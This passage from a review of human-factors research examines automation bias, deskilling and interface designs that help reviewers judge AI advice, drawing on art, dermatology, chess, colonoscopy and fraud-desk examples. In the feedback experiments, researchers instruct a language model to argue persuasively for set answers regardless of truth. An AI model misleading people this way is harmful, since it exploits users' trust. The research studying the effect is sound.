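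He also reports two existing measures of how people use advice. Relative AI Reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative Self-Reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their right answer when the AI was wrong. A reviewer who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, while one who ignores it has the reverse.

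In two of the datasets, people made 24 judgments each and received wrong advice on five. One covers 244 non-experts who judged art, and the other covers 223 dermatologists with an average of 15.5 years' experience.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy after wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | −17.2 | −7.1 |
| RSR: kept a right answer against wrong advice | 66.6% | 85.1% |
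| RAIR: corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 30.6% | 10.0% |

The dermatologists lost less, but they also took little advice of any kind. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves only one time in ten. Some of their protection may therefore have come from a general reluctance to change their minds rather than an ability to recognise bad advice. The tasks and people differed too much to compare the two professions directly.

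The same trade-off appears between individuals in the art data. People who stayed more accurate after wrong advice tended to be less accurate on the 19 cases where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). An organisation that tested its reviewers only with wrong advice would give its highest rating to a reviewer who ignored the AI completely.

Liu's third dataset shows why it matters what people answer before they see the advice. Across six versions of a trip-planning task, accuracy after wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72%. Most of that variation was already there before people saw the advice, which lowered their accuracy by only 1.6 points on average. The wide range is therefore not evidence that some versions made people far more vulnerable to wrong advice than others.

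The chess dataset is the only one of the five that records what people do when an AI gets worse. A hundred people each made 30 decisions about chess moves with an AI's advice. For one group, the AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after the 20th decision. This group chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten decisions before the drop. That fell to 20.8% in the next five decisions, about the same as the AI, and rose to 32.8% in the last five.

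Liu summarises such a sequence by dividing later accuracy by earlier accuracy and averaging the results. The ratios for the two windows after the drop were 30% and 47%, so people kept an average of about 38.5% of their earlier performance. Only 4 of the 48 people whose earlier scores were high enough for this calculation got back to 90% of their previous level.

Part of that loss was unavoidable, because the earlier accuracy included the benefit of good advice. The measure therefore can't show whether players did worse than they would have without the AI, but it does show that they adapted slowly. The moves they preferred before seeing the advice didn't get worse in the same way, so the loss came from the advice rather than from harder positions or tiredness. Ten decisions after the drop are too few to tell whether the players would eventually have recovered.

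### What feedback changes

Many reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, or learn it only weeks later. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. Participants, who were students in the first three experiments, answered 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with a language model and could change their answers. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

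In the first experiment, participants learned the right answer after every conversation. An adviser that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 95% of participants to accept its answer in the fifth, while one that had been wrong in all four still persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, participants got no feedback, and the adviser's record made almost no difference (90% and 89%).

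In these two experiments, people had little confidence in their own answer to the final question. In the third, they had answered the final question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have conversations or see only a one-line hint. The table shows how many people in the conversation groups gave up their correct answer.

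| | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned to resist an adviser that had always been wrong only when they received feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38% and 48% could have been due to chance.

The left-hand column is more worrying for a bank or hospital whose AI has worked well so far. When an adviser with a perfect record suddenly gave wrong advice, people who had received feedback were more likely to be misled. Confirmation that the AI has been right builds trust, which makes people more likely to accept its first errors after a change. Feedback protects people only after it has revealed some of those errors.

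Even without feedback, people had some sense that the advice was wrong. In the first conversations of the first two experiments, the adviser changed people's minds 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. But people who rejected a wrong argument didn't become more cautious in later conversations. After the second experiment, participants said that the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes than the always-right one, but not more than the one that was right half the time.

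The advisers in these experiments were bad from the start instead of getting worse over time, and they argued as persuasively as they could. Most AI recommendations in banks and hospitals come with less argument. The one-line hints may be more like a risk score, and they misled far fewer people. When people got feedback, only 6% gave up a right answer because of a hint from a source that had always been wrong, compared with 25% when the source had always been right.

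Feedback works less well when the AI's reliability changes gradually. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) had 80 online workers judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels, with help from an automated assistant. The workers learned the right answer after each of 300 trials. The assistant's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points for one group and rose from 50% to 100% for the other.

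Neither group adjusted its trust to match these changes. Workers who started with the accurate assistant trusted it more throughout the experiment, and their own accuracy fell along with the assistant's. They may have had little choice but to rely on it, since the split between the colours was only 51 to 49. Still, an assistant that loses 10 points of accuracy every 50 trials is probably closer to real drift than an adviser that is wrong every time.

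Doubting the AI's advice isn't enough if the reviewer accepts it anyway. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 invented cases each, with wrong AI recommendations in 11 of them. Participants rated their trust in each recommendation before they learned whether it was right. They rated the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale but still accepted half of them. They also rejected about 16% of the right ones.

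Those decisions were right 66% of the time, compared with 48% for the AI. The study didn't measure how often the clinicians would have been right without the AI. It also counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the figures may overstate how much of the wrong advice the clinicians actively rejected.

### Doctors with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of whether errors in AI advice mislead physicians who have been trained to evaluate it. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o along with their usual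 sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

Three other physicians, who didn't know which group a participant belonged to, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

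These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, scores on the three flawed cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect occurs even when doctors aren't forced to look at the advice.

The trial compared bad advice with good advice but had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the planted errors made physicians do worse than they would have alone. It also included no untrained physicians, so the training may have helped, but not enough. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

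Learning about one's own limits may not help much either. In a logical reasoning experiment that supplied one of Liu's five datasets, a tutorial reduced the error in people's estimates of their own performance by about a third, among those who had misjudged it at first. The tutorial had no clear effect on how often they were right after receiving wrong advice.

### Why people follow bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. Researchers have suggested several causes, which call for different remedies. The experiments help distinguish between these causes.

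Anchoring may contribute to the problem, but people follow bad advice even without it. Anchoring happens when an answer seen early influences how a person interprets the evidence. For example, a doctor who reads "abnormal" first may listen for a murmur and think she hears one. If anchoring were the main cause, people who answer before seeing the advice should be much harder to mislead. But the participants in the art and dermatology studies all answered first, as did the students who talked to the advisers, and many still changed right answers to wrong ones. In the heart-sound experiment, answering first gave no protection.

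Another explanation is that people learn to trust the AI while it works well and don't adjust when it stops. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

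Everyone in that study received the ten accurate suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions contributed. The experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Holland and Neyedli are better evidence because they varied what people experienced first. In both, a good early record increased later trust or reliance, at least when people got feedback.

Early experience can't be the whole explanation, because people relied heavily on the language-model advisers from the first conversation. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, members of the public came to agree with a language model in 83% of first conversations where it disagreed with them, compared with 50% for human advisers. People seem to have much of this trust before they see how the AI performs, and a claim of 96% accuracy, like the one in the heart-sound experiment, may increase it further.

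People may also give in because they lose confidence in themselves. Jones and colleagues found that people were easier to persuade when they had been less sure of their answer. If disagreeing with the AI makes reviewers doubt themselves, a failing AI could weaken the judgment that should correct it. The heart-sound experiment fits this explanation, since confidence fell while unassisted accuracy stayed about the same. But the researchers found the pattern in an exploratory analysis, and people might have lost confidence because they were getting tired. In Holland and Neyedli's experiment, where people could check their own accuracy after every trial, self-confidence stayed stable as the assistant got worse.

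Errors were frequent in these experiments. The AI was wrong in half of the trained physicians' cases in the flawed group, in 11 of the clinicians' 21 cases, and in all ten recordings of the last heart-sound block. The rarity of errors therefore can't explain why reviewers missed them. The experiments also don't show how people behave when an AI is wrong once in 50 or 100 cases, as it might be in a well-run hospital, where reviewers could easily be less attentive.

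When errors are rare, even a fully alert reviewer will find it hard to detect that the AI has got worse. Suppose a radiologist reads 200 scans a week with an AI that is wrong about 2% of them. She catches half of its errors and wrongly disagrees with 5% of its correct answers, which makes about 12 disagreements a week. If the AI's error rate triples to 6%, she will disagree with it about 15 times. Her weekly count normally varies by three or four, so she could easily reach 15 in a week when the AI had not changed.

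If 20 such radiologists use the same AI, their combined count rises from about 236 to 308 a week, a far larger rise than chance would produce. A department that records every disagreement could notice the change within a week, even if none of its radiologists did. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients, should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions.

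## Does long use of AI weaken the reviewer's own skill?

Automation can take away the practice that people need for the work it leaves them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this argument about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, including taking over when something goes wrong. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation, but operators get little practice because they usually just watch the machine.

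The argument has four premises. Skills fade when people don't use them. People build up knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. The cases left to people are harder than average. A workforce can rely for years on skills it learned before automation, so the problem may stay hidden until those people leave.

Recent studies of doctors have tested whether relying on automation makes skills fade, which is known as deskilling, and have begun to test how people learn with an AI. When the AI defers cases it can't decide, the work left to the reviewer is harder by design. The premise about later generations is the least tested, because a proper test would have to follow people trained with AI into independent work.

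### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy suits this question because it has a standard measure of skill, the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the clinics used the AI on some days and not on others.

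The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes at the same time. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study had no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

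Patients in the second period were also slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of patients were examined. Chance may also have exaggerated the fall, because unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points.

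The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the original 28.4%. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas. Similar clinics that never received the AI would have helped to settle this, but the study included none.

Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) did have a comparison group in their much larger American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. Detection rose by 4.2 points at 42 veterans' facilities that received AI and fell by 0.7 points at 97 that hadn't yet. But they measured the benefit of having the AI available, and concluded that its effect on doctors' own skill was still unknown.

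Several doctors responded to the Polish study in letters. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination. Their letter has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

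### Later studies found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Share with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
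|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using the AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary.

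The Norwegian result has another possible explanation. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The estimate for these doctors is also imprecise. Its 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The study also didn't count smaller polyps, so it would have missed any decline in finding them.

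*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre in Japan for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline, and the doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could have masked a loss of skill. Together, the three studies suggest that a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors is unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

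### Lost skill, missing skill and lower effort

A reviewer may perform badly because she has lost a skill, because she never acquired it, or because she tries less hard when an AI is there. An organisation needs to know which, because more practice helps someone who has lost a skill, while a trainee who never had it needs teaching. A reviewer who is only trying less hard can still do the job when the AI is down, provided she knows it is.

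Testing people with the AI switched off is the simplest way to tell these apart.

| Cause | First cases without the AI | After weeks of unassisted practice |
|---|---|---|
| Lower effort while the AI is on | As good as before the AI | No further change |
| Lost skill | Worse than before the AI | Gradual recovery |
| Skill never acquired | Worse than colleagues trained without AI | Gradual improvement, with no earlier level to regain |

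Habit makes it harder to test whether a reviewer has lost skill. A doctor who is used to waiting for the AI's markings may search less thoroughly even on a day without them, which looks like lost skill. Telling her that the next cases are a test, or rewarding her for each finding, should restore her effort at once but not a skill she has lost. A comparison group without AI is also necessary, because performance can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

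Budzyń and colleagues can't say whether the doctors lost ability or made less effort. They propose that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, which is more a matter of effort than ability. They cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when an AI was on, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. A change of habit also seems more plausible than a loss of ability, because the doctors had many years of experience and had used the AI for only about three months.

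Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that, in his research, assistance that gives direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time than assistance that supports people's own deliberation. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. He gives no figures in the article. People encountered the errors while using the system, so lower effort could explain the result without any loss of skill.

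An MIT study tested how well people could judge whether news items were real, both with a chatbot's help and alone. According to the MIT Media Lab, the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. *Over-reliance on chatbots can diminish critical-thinking skills, study finds*, a news digest by AInauten, reports that by the fourth week the 67 participants did 15.3% worse on new items without help. About a quarter of them believed they had improved. If reviewers misjudge their own skill like this, an organisation can't rely on them to report that they need practice. But the participants weren't professionals, and some may just have stopped trying as hard.

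### AI as a teacher

An AI can also help people learn. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five trials with 3,158 patients, found that trainees and other less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI.

Better results with the AI don't show that trainees have learned anything. In Norway, the less experienced doctors' rate stayed above its starting point after they stopped using the AI, but the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The meta-analysis lists AI's effect on later unassisted work as the priority for future research. Such studies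 should randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, then test both groups without it.

How much a learner gains seems to depend on who decides when the AI helps. INSEAD Knowledge describes a chess training experiment in which some learners could ask an AI for help whenever they liked, while the system decided when to help the others. Those with help on demand learned less than half as much as the others. They knew they were relying on it too much, but they used it more over time.

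An earlier school experiment, from 2024, gave pupils a version of ChatGPT designed to tutor them on practice problems. Many simply asked it for the answers. According to The Hechinger Report, pupils who used the tutor did no better on a later test than those who had practised alone.

One likely reason is that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, describes this "generation effect" in a brief on AI. A trainee analyst who reads the model's score before looking at a payment gets less of this benefit. She may process as many alerts as her colleagues and still be unable to work without the score. Her employer would be unlikely to notice, because she has no earlier, higher level of skill to compare with.

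### When people can safely give up a skill

Losing a skill isn't always a problem. Few accountants can still do long division quickly, but they don't need to, because calculators are dependable and easy to replace. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument for medicine. If an AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can focus more on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about each polyp. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable, working poorly or misleading.

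Doctors may not use the freed attention well. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that without the AI, doctors there found more large adenomas and found invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. However, the researchers matched the patients instead of randomly assigning them, so differences between patients could also explain the result.

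The case for giving up a skill depends on how often people will need it. Suppose a clinic reads 1,000 scans a day and gets 900 right with its AI. Without the AI, doctors who are in practice get 800 right and doctors who are out of practice get 700. Each day of practice without the AI therefore causes 100 extra errors, and being in practice prevents 100 errors each day the AI is unusable. If one practice day in 20 is enough to maintain the skill, practice is worthwhile only if the AI is unusable more than one day in 20. If the AI is down only two days a year, practice causes far more errors than it prevents.

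A changing risk alters this calculation. Arithmetic stays the same, so a calculator that worked last year will work this year, but a fraud model's past record is weak evidence of how well it will catch a new scam. Suppose that once in four years, a change in the patients makes the clinic's AI useless for three months, or about 60 of 1,000 working days. Fifty practice days would add 5,000 errors and prevent about 6,000. Nobody can know in advance how often such failures will happen, but a bank whose opponents adapt should expect more of them than a clinic does.

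The calculation also assumes that someone notices the failure and switches the AI off. Reviewers with weak skills of their own are less likely to notice, because their disagreements with the AI are weak evidence that it is wrong. A second AI may not be a dependable fallback either, since one that learned from the same past cases will probably fail on the same new ones.

### Practice without the AI

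Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly call on organisations that use AI agents to use rotation to protect overseers' attention and to adopt procedures that preserve their professional skills. The position paper doesn't test whether these measures work.

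Moving an analyst to another screen every two hours may keep her alert, but it won't maintain her skill if every screen shows the AI's score. To maintain that skill, she has to do some of her work without seeing the score.

Aviation is the usual model for this kind of practice. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills. The finding supports the premise that even professionals lose skills they don't use, but it is a weaker guide to how much practice a fraud analyst needs, because flying by hand depends on fine motor control and a pilot immediately sees how the aircraft responds.

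The colonoscopy studies raise doubts about whether unassisted work is enough to preserve skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, far more than any practice schedule would require, yet their detection rate fell. Either regular unassisted work didn't prevent a loss of skill, or something else caused the fall, in which case the study gives no reason to schedule such work. In Japan, however, where half of the rooms had no AI, detection did not decline.

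Feedback may determine how much a reviewer learns from working without AI. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so she can work without AI for months and learn little. At the invented fraud desk from the earlier sections, an analyst who read 20 random alerts a day from the low-scoring band C, with the scores hidden, would see a fraud about once every three days. In band B, she would see about two a day. Adding past cases with known outcomes would give her more frauds to learn from and let her check her answers immediately, without putting any customer's money at risk.

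Practising on old cases only maintains the skill of recognising old frauds. Bainbridge saw the same limit in simulators, which can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general strategies and having operators practise solving problems with the information they have. A fraud desk could give analysts payments that victims reported in the past week, hide the scores, and ask them to work out what had happened from the account histories. New analysts could start with such cases before they see any scores.

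## What helps reviewers keep their own judgement?

A reviewer who has kept her skill may still not use it when the AI's recommendation is already on the screen. Designers have tried changing what she sees, when she sees it, or the rest of her job. Some of these changes raise accuracy in experiments, but often only because people agree with the AI more often, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong.

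Schöffer et al. (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that how much people rely on an AI should be considered separately from how good their decisions are. This distinction matters when a risk changes, because agreeing with the AI more often helps only while the AI is reliable.

A simple measure of discernment is the share of right advice a reviewer accepts minus the share of wrong advice she accepts. A reviewer who accepts everything scores zero, as does one who tosses a coin. A reviewer who never misjudges the advice scores 100 points.

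### Explanations

Designers add explanations so that a reviewer can check the reasons behind a recommendation and reject it when the reasons are poor. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high.

GPT-5.1, a language model, had assessed every car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together. All participants saw the overall verdict. Depending on their group, they also saw the two separate verdicts, written explanations, or both. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the separate verdicts agreed and when they disagreed.

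| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Appropriate reliance, which here equals the share of correct decisions, rose by about five points, but discernment hardly changed. People got more answers right because they agreed more with an AI that was more accurate than they were. If they kept accepting right and wrong advice at these rates while the AI got worse, the fuller display would lead to fewer correct decisions once the AI was right in fewer than about 47% of cases.

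Across all four groups, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of decisions. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overrides introduced errors more than twice as often as they corrected them. This was still slightly better than chance, since overriding this AI at random would introduce three errors for each one corrected.

When the separate verdicts on a car agreed, showing them raised the acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but also cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have taken the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and their agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right. Showing the verdicts made almost no difference when they conflicted. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing them only when they conflict, but haven't tested this.

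Written explanations did somewhat better. They raised the acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. But the researchers found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. They think one reason is that the explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict without adding evidence about the car. If so, a fraud analyst would get more from a fact she can check, such as the date the receiving account opened, than from a list of the factors behind the score.

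### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing began in medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs prompt doctors to question their first impression before acting on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 online participants who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

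Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These three conditions gave similar results, so the table combines them.

| | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
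| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced the damage from wrong advice, though people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. It didn't raise overall accuracy, and the averages imply that people did slightly worse with it when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72% without it. On that rough calculation, discernment rose from about 8 points to 19, a much larger improvement than in the car experiment.

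In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, which tested a deteriorating AI, answering before seeing the AI's advice gave no protection, even when every recommendation was wrong. If answering first helps people reject wrong advice, it should have become more valuable as the AI got worse, because there was more wrong advice to reject.

The kind of error may explain part of the difference. In the meal experiment, the AI erred by overlooking the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. Anyone who looked carefully could see that the rice on the plate was missing from the list. A doctor who replays an ambiguous heart sound gets no such proof. Cognitive forcing makes people look again, which probably helps most when a second look can show whether the AI is right.

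Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest another reason: doctors may treat the AI as an authority even after forming their own opinion. Answering first would then show a doctor each disagreement with the AI but give her no reason to prefer her own answer. Chance may also have contributed, as the groups were small.

Other experiments suggest a limited effect. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, AI advice helped people detect deepfakes, but it made no difference whether they saw the advice while deciding or after a first judgment. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate quantities in images, first alone and then with a language model's advice. Three interventions reduced over-reliance but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or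 rejecting the advice.

Staff may also resist cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they trusted and liked least. In those cases, people who enjoy demanding mental work made fully correct replacements more often under cognitive forcing, but the gain for others could have been due to chance.

There is still a case for having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues note that this habit may help preserve diagnostic skill. It also gives the organisation an ongoing baseline of how reviewers perform without the AI and a count of how often they disagree with it.

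### Advice only on request

A reviewer who has to ask for advice can finish the easy cases alone and consult the AI when she is unsure. In a large randomised experiment by Nair, Gressel and colleagues, people who received assistance only on request engaged with it more critically and were misled less often than people who received it unasked. They may have judged the advice better, or they may simply have used the AI less, in which case they would also have missed some good advice.

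Being free to ignore an AI's help doesn't, on its own, strongly protect reviewers' judgement. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, errors planted in ChatGPT's advice misled physicians who were free to ignore it. The chess learners who could choose when to get help used it more and more.

A bank can't easily hide all of a fraud model's advice from its analysts. They see only the payments that the model flags, so they know it found each one suspicious. But the bank can withhold the exact score and the reasons until an analyst asks for them, and it can mix in randomly chosen payments so that analysts can infer less from being sent one.

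### Nudges and stated confidence

A behavioural nudge changes how people see a choice without taking any option away. Qazi and colleagues tested one on 72 physicians trained in AI, who diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations alone or with two cues. The first cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations. The second gave an accuracy rating for the specific case, shown as a number and a traffic light and based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in.

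Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, which used an older version of ChatGPT, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. Cues that recovered about half of such a loss would be valuable, but the interval also includes a gain of little more than one point.

The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show how much came from rejecting errors and how much from making better use of good advice. The trial also tested the cues together, so either one might account for most of the effect. The results appeared as a preprint in June 2026. The trial's registration listed 50 participants, so it would help to know when and why the number grew to 72.

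The traffic light nudges physicians and also gives them a second opinion from three other models, so a physician who follows it relies on four models instead of one. This could improve discernment as long as the other models don't share the first one's mistakes. The other models may be better at spotting errors that researchers have inserted than errors that language models tend to make. All four could be wrong about a new disease or scam, and the car experiment suggests that people would find their agreement reassuring.

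The benchmark figure has a different weakness, since it describes past performance. If the AI gets worse and the old figure stays on the screen, the figure will encourage reviewers to trust the AI more than they should.

An AI's stated confidence in each answer is easier to provide. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. Participants answered each question alone, then with the AI's advice, and then with the advice and one of six aids. Wrong advice led them to abandon 94 of the 203 answers they had got right alone.

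Accuracy improved in the group that saw the AI's confidence beside their own (p = 0.004). It did not clearly improve among people who answered reflective questions generated by the AI, or among those who only stated their own confidence. This is weak evidence about whether people can tell right advice from wrong, because each group had just 18 people and the comparison doesn't separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. In the meal-photograph experiment, a warning that the AI was uncertain did not clearly improve on an explanation alone.

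A model's confidence can help a reviewer judge which outputs to trust because it varies from case to case, but only if it stays calibrated. Suppose a fraud model is right in 90 of every 100 cases where its confidence is 90%. When a new scam appears, its confidence might still be 90% even though it is right in only 60 of every 100 cases. An analyst who has learned to focus on low-confidence cases will check these the least. A bank that shows analysts the model's confidence therefore has to keep comparing it with recent outcomes.

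### Responding to the reviewer's trust

The same display can affect trusting and sceptical reviewers differently. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore made the interface respond to how much people trusted the AI at the time. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and its confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

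Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when they started a case with high trust in it, and 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% otherwise. Changes in trust therefore reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

The researchers showed people reasons for the advice when their trust was low and reasons against it when their trust was high. At best, this reduced inappropriate reliance by 38% and improved accuracy by 20%. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high made them accept less wrong advice but didn't stop them from rejecting right advice. The results are promising because the method addressed both errors, but each condition had only 20 doctors or 30 members of the public.

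The method is harder to use at work. It needs a trust rating after every case, because Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone. Participants also found out the right answer immediately.

This interface has a more serious problem when the risk changes. The simulated AI's average accuracy was stable, so low trust in it was often a mistake. But if a real AI begins to fail and a reviewer rightly loses trust in it, the interface will start giving her reasons to follow its advice. A safer version would respond to the gap between her trust and the AI's recent accuracy, but the organisation would need to know that accuracy first.

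### Feedback on one's own reliance

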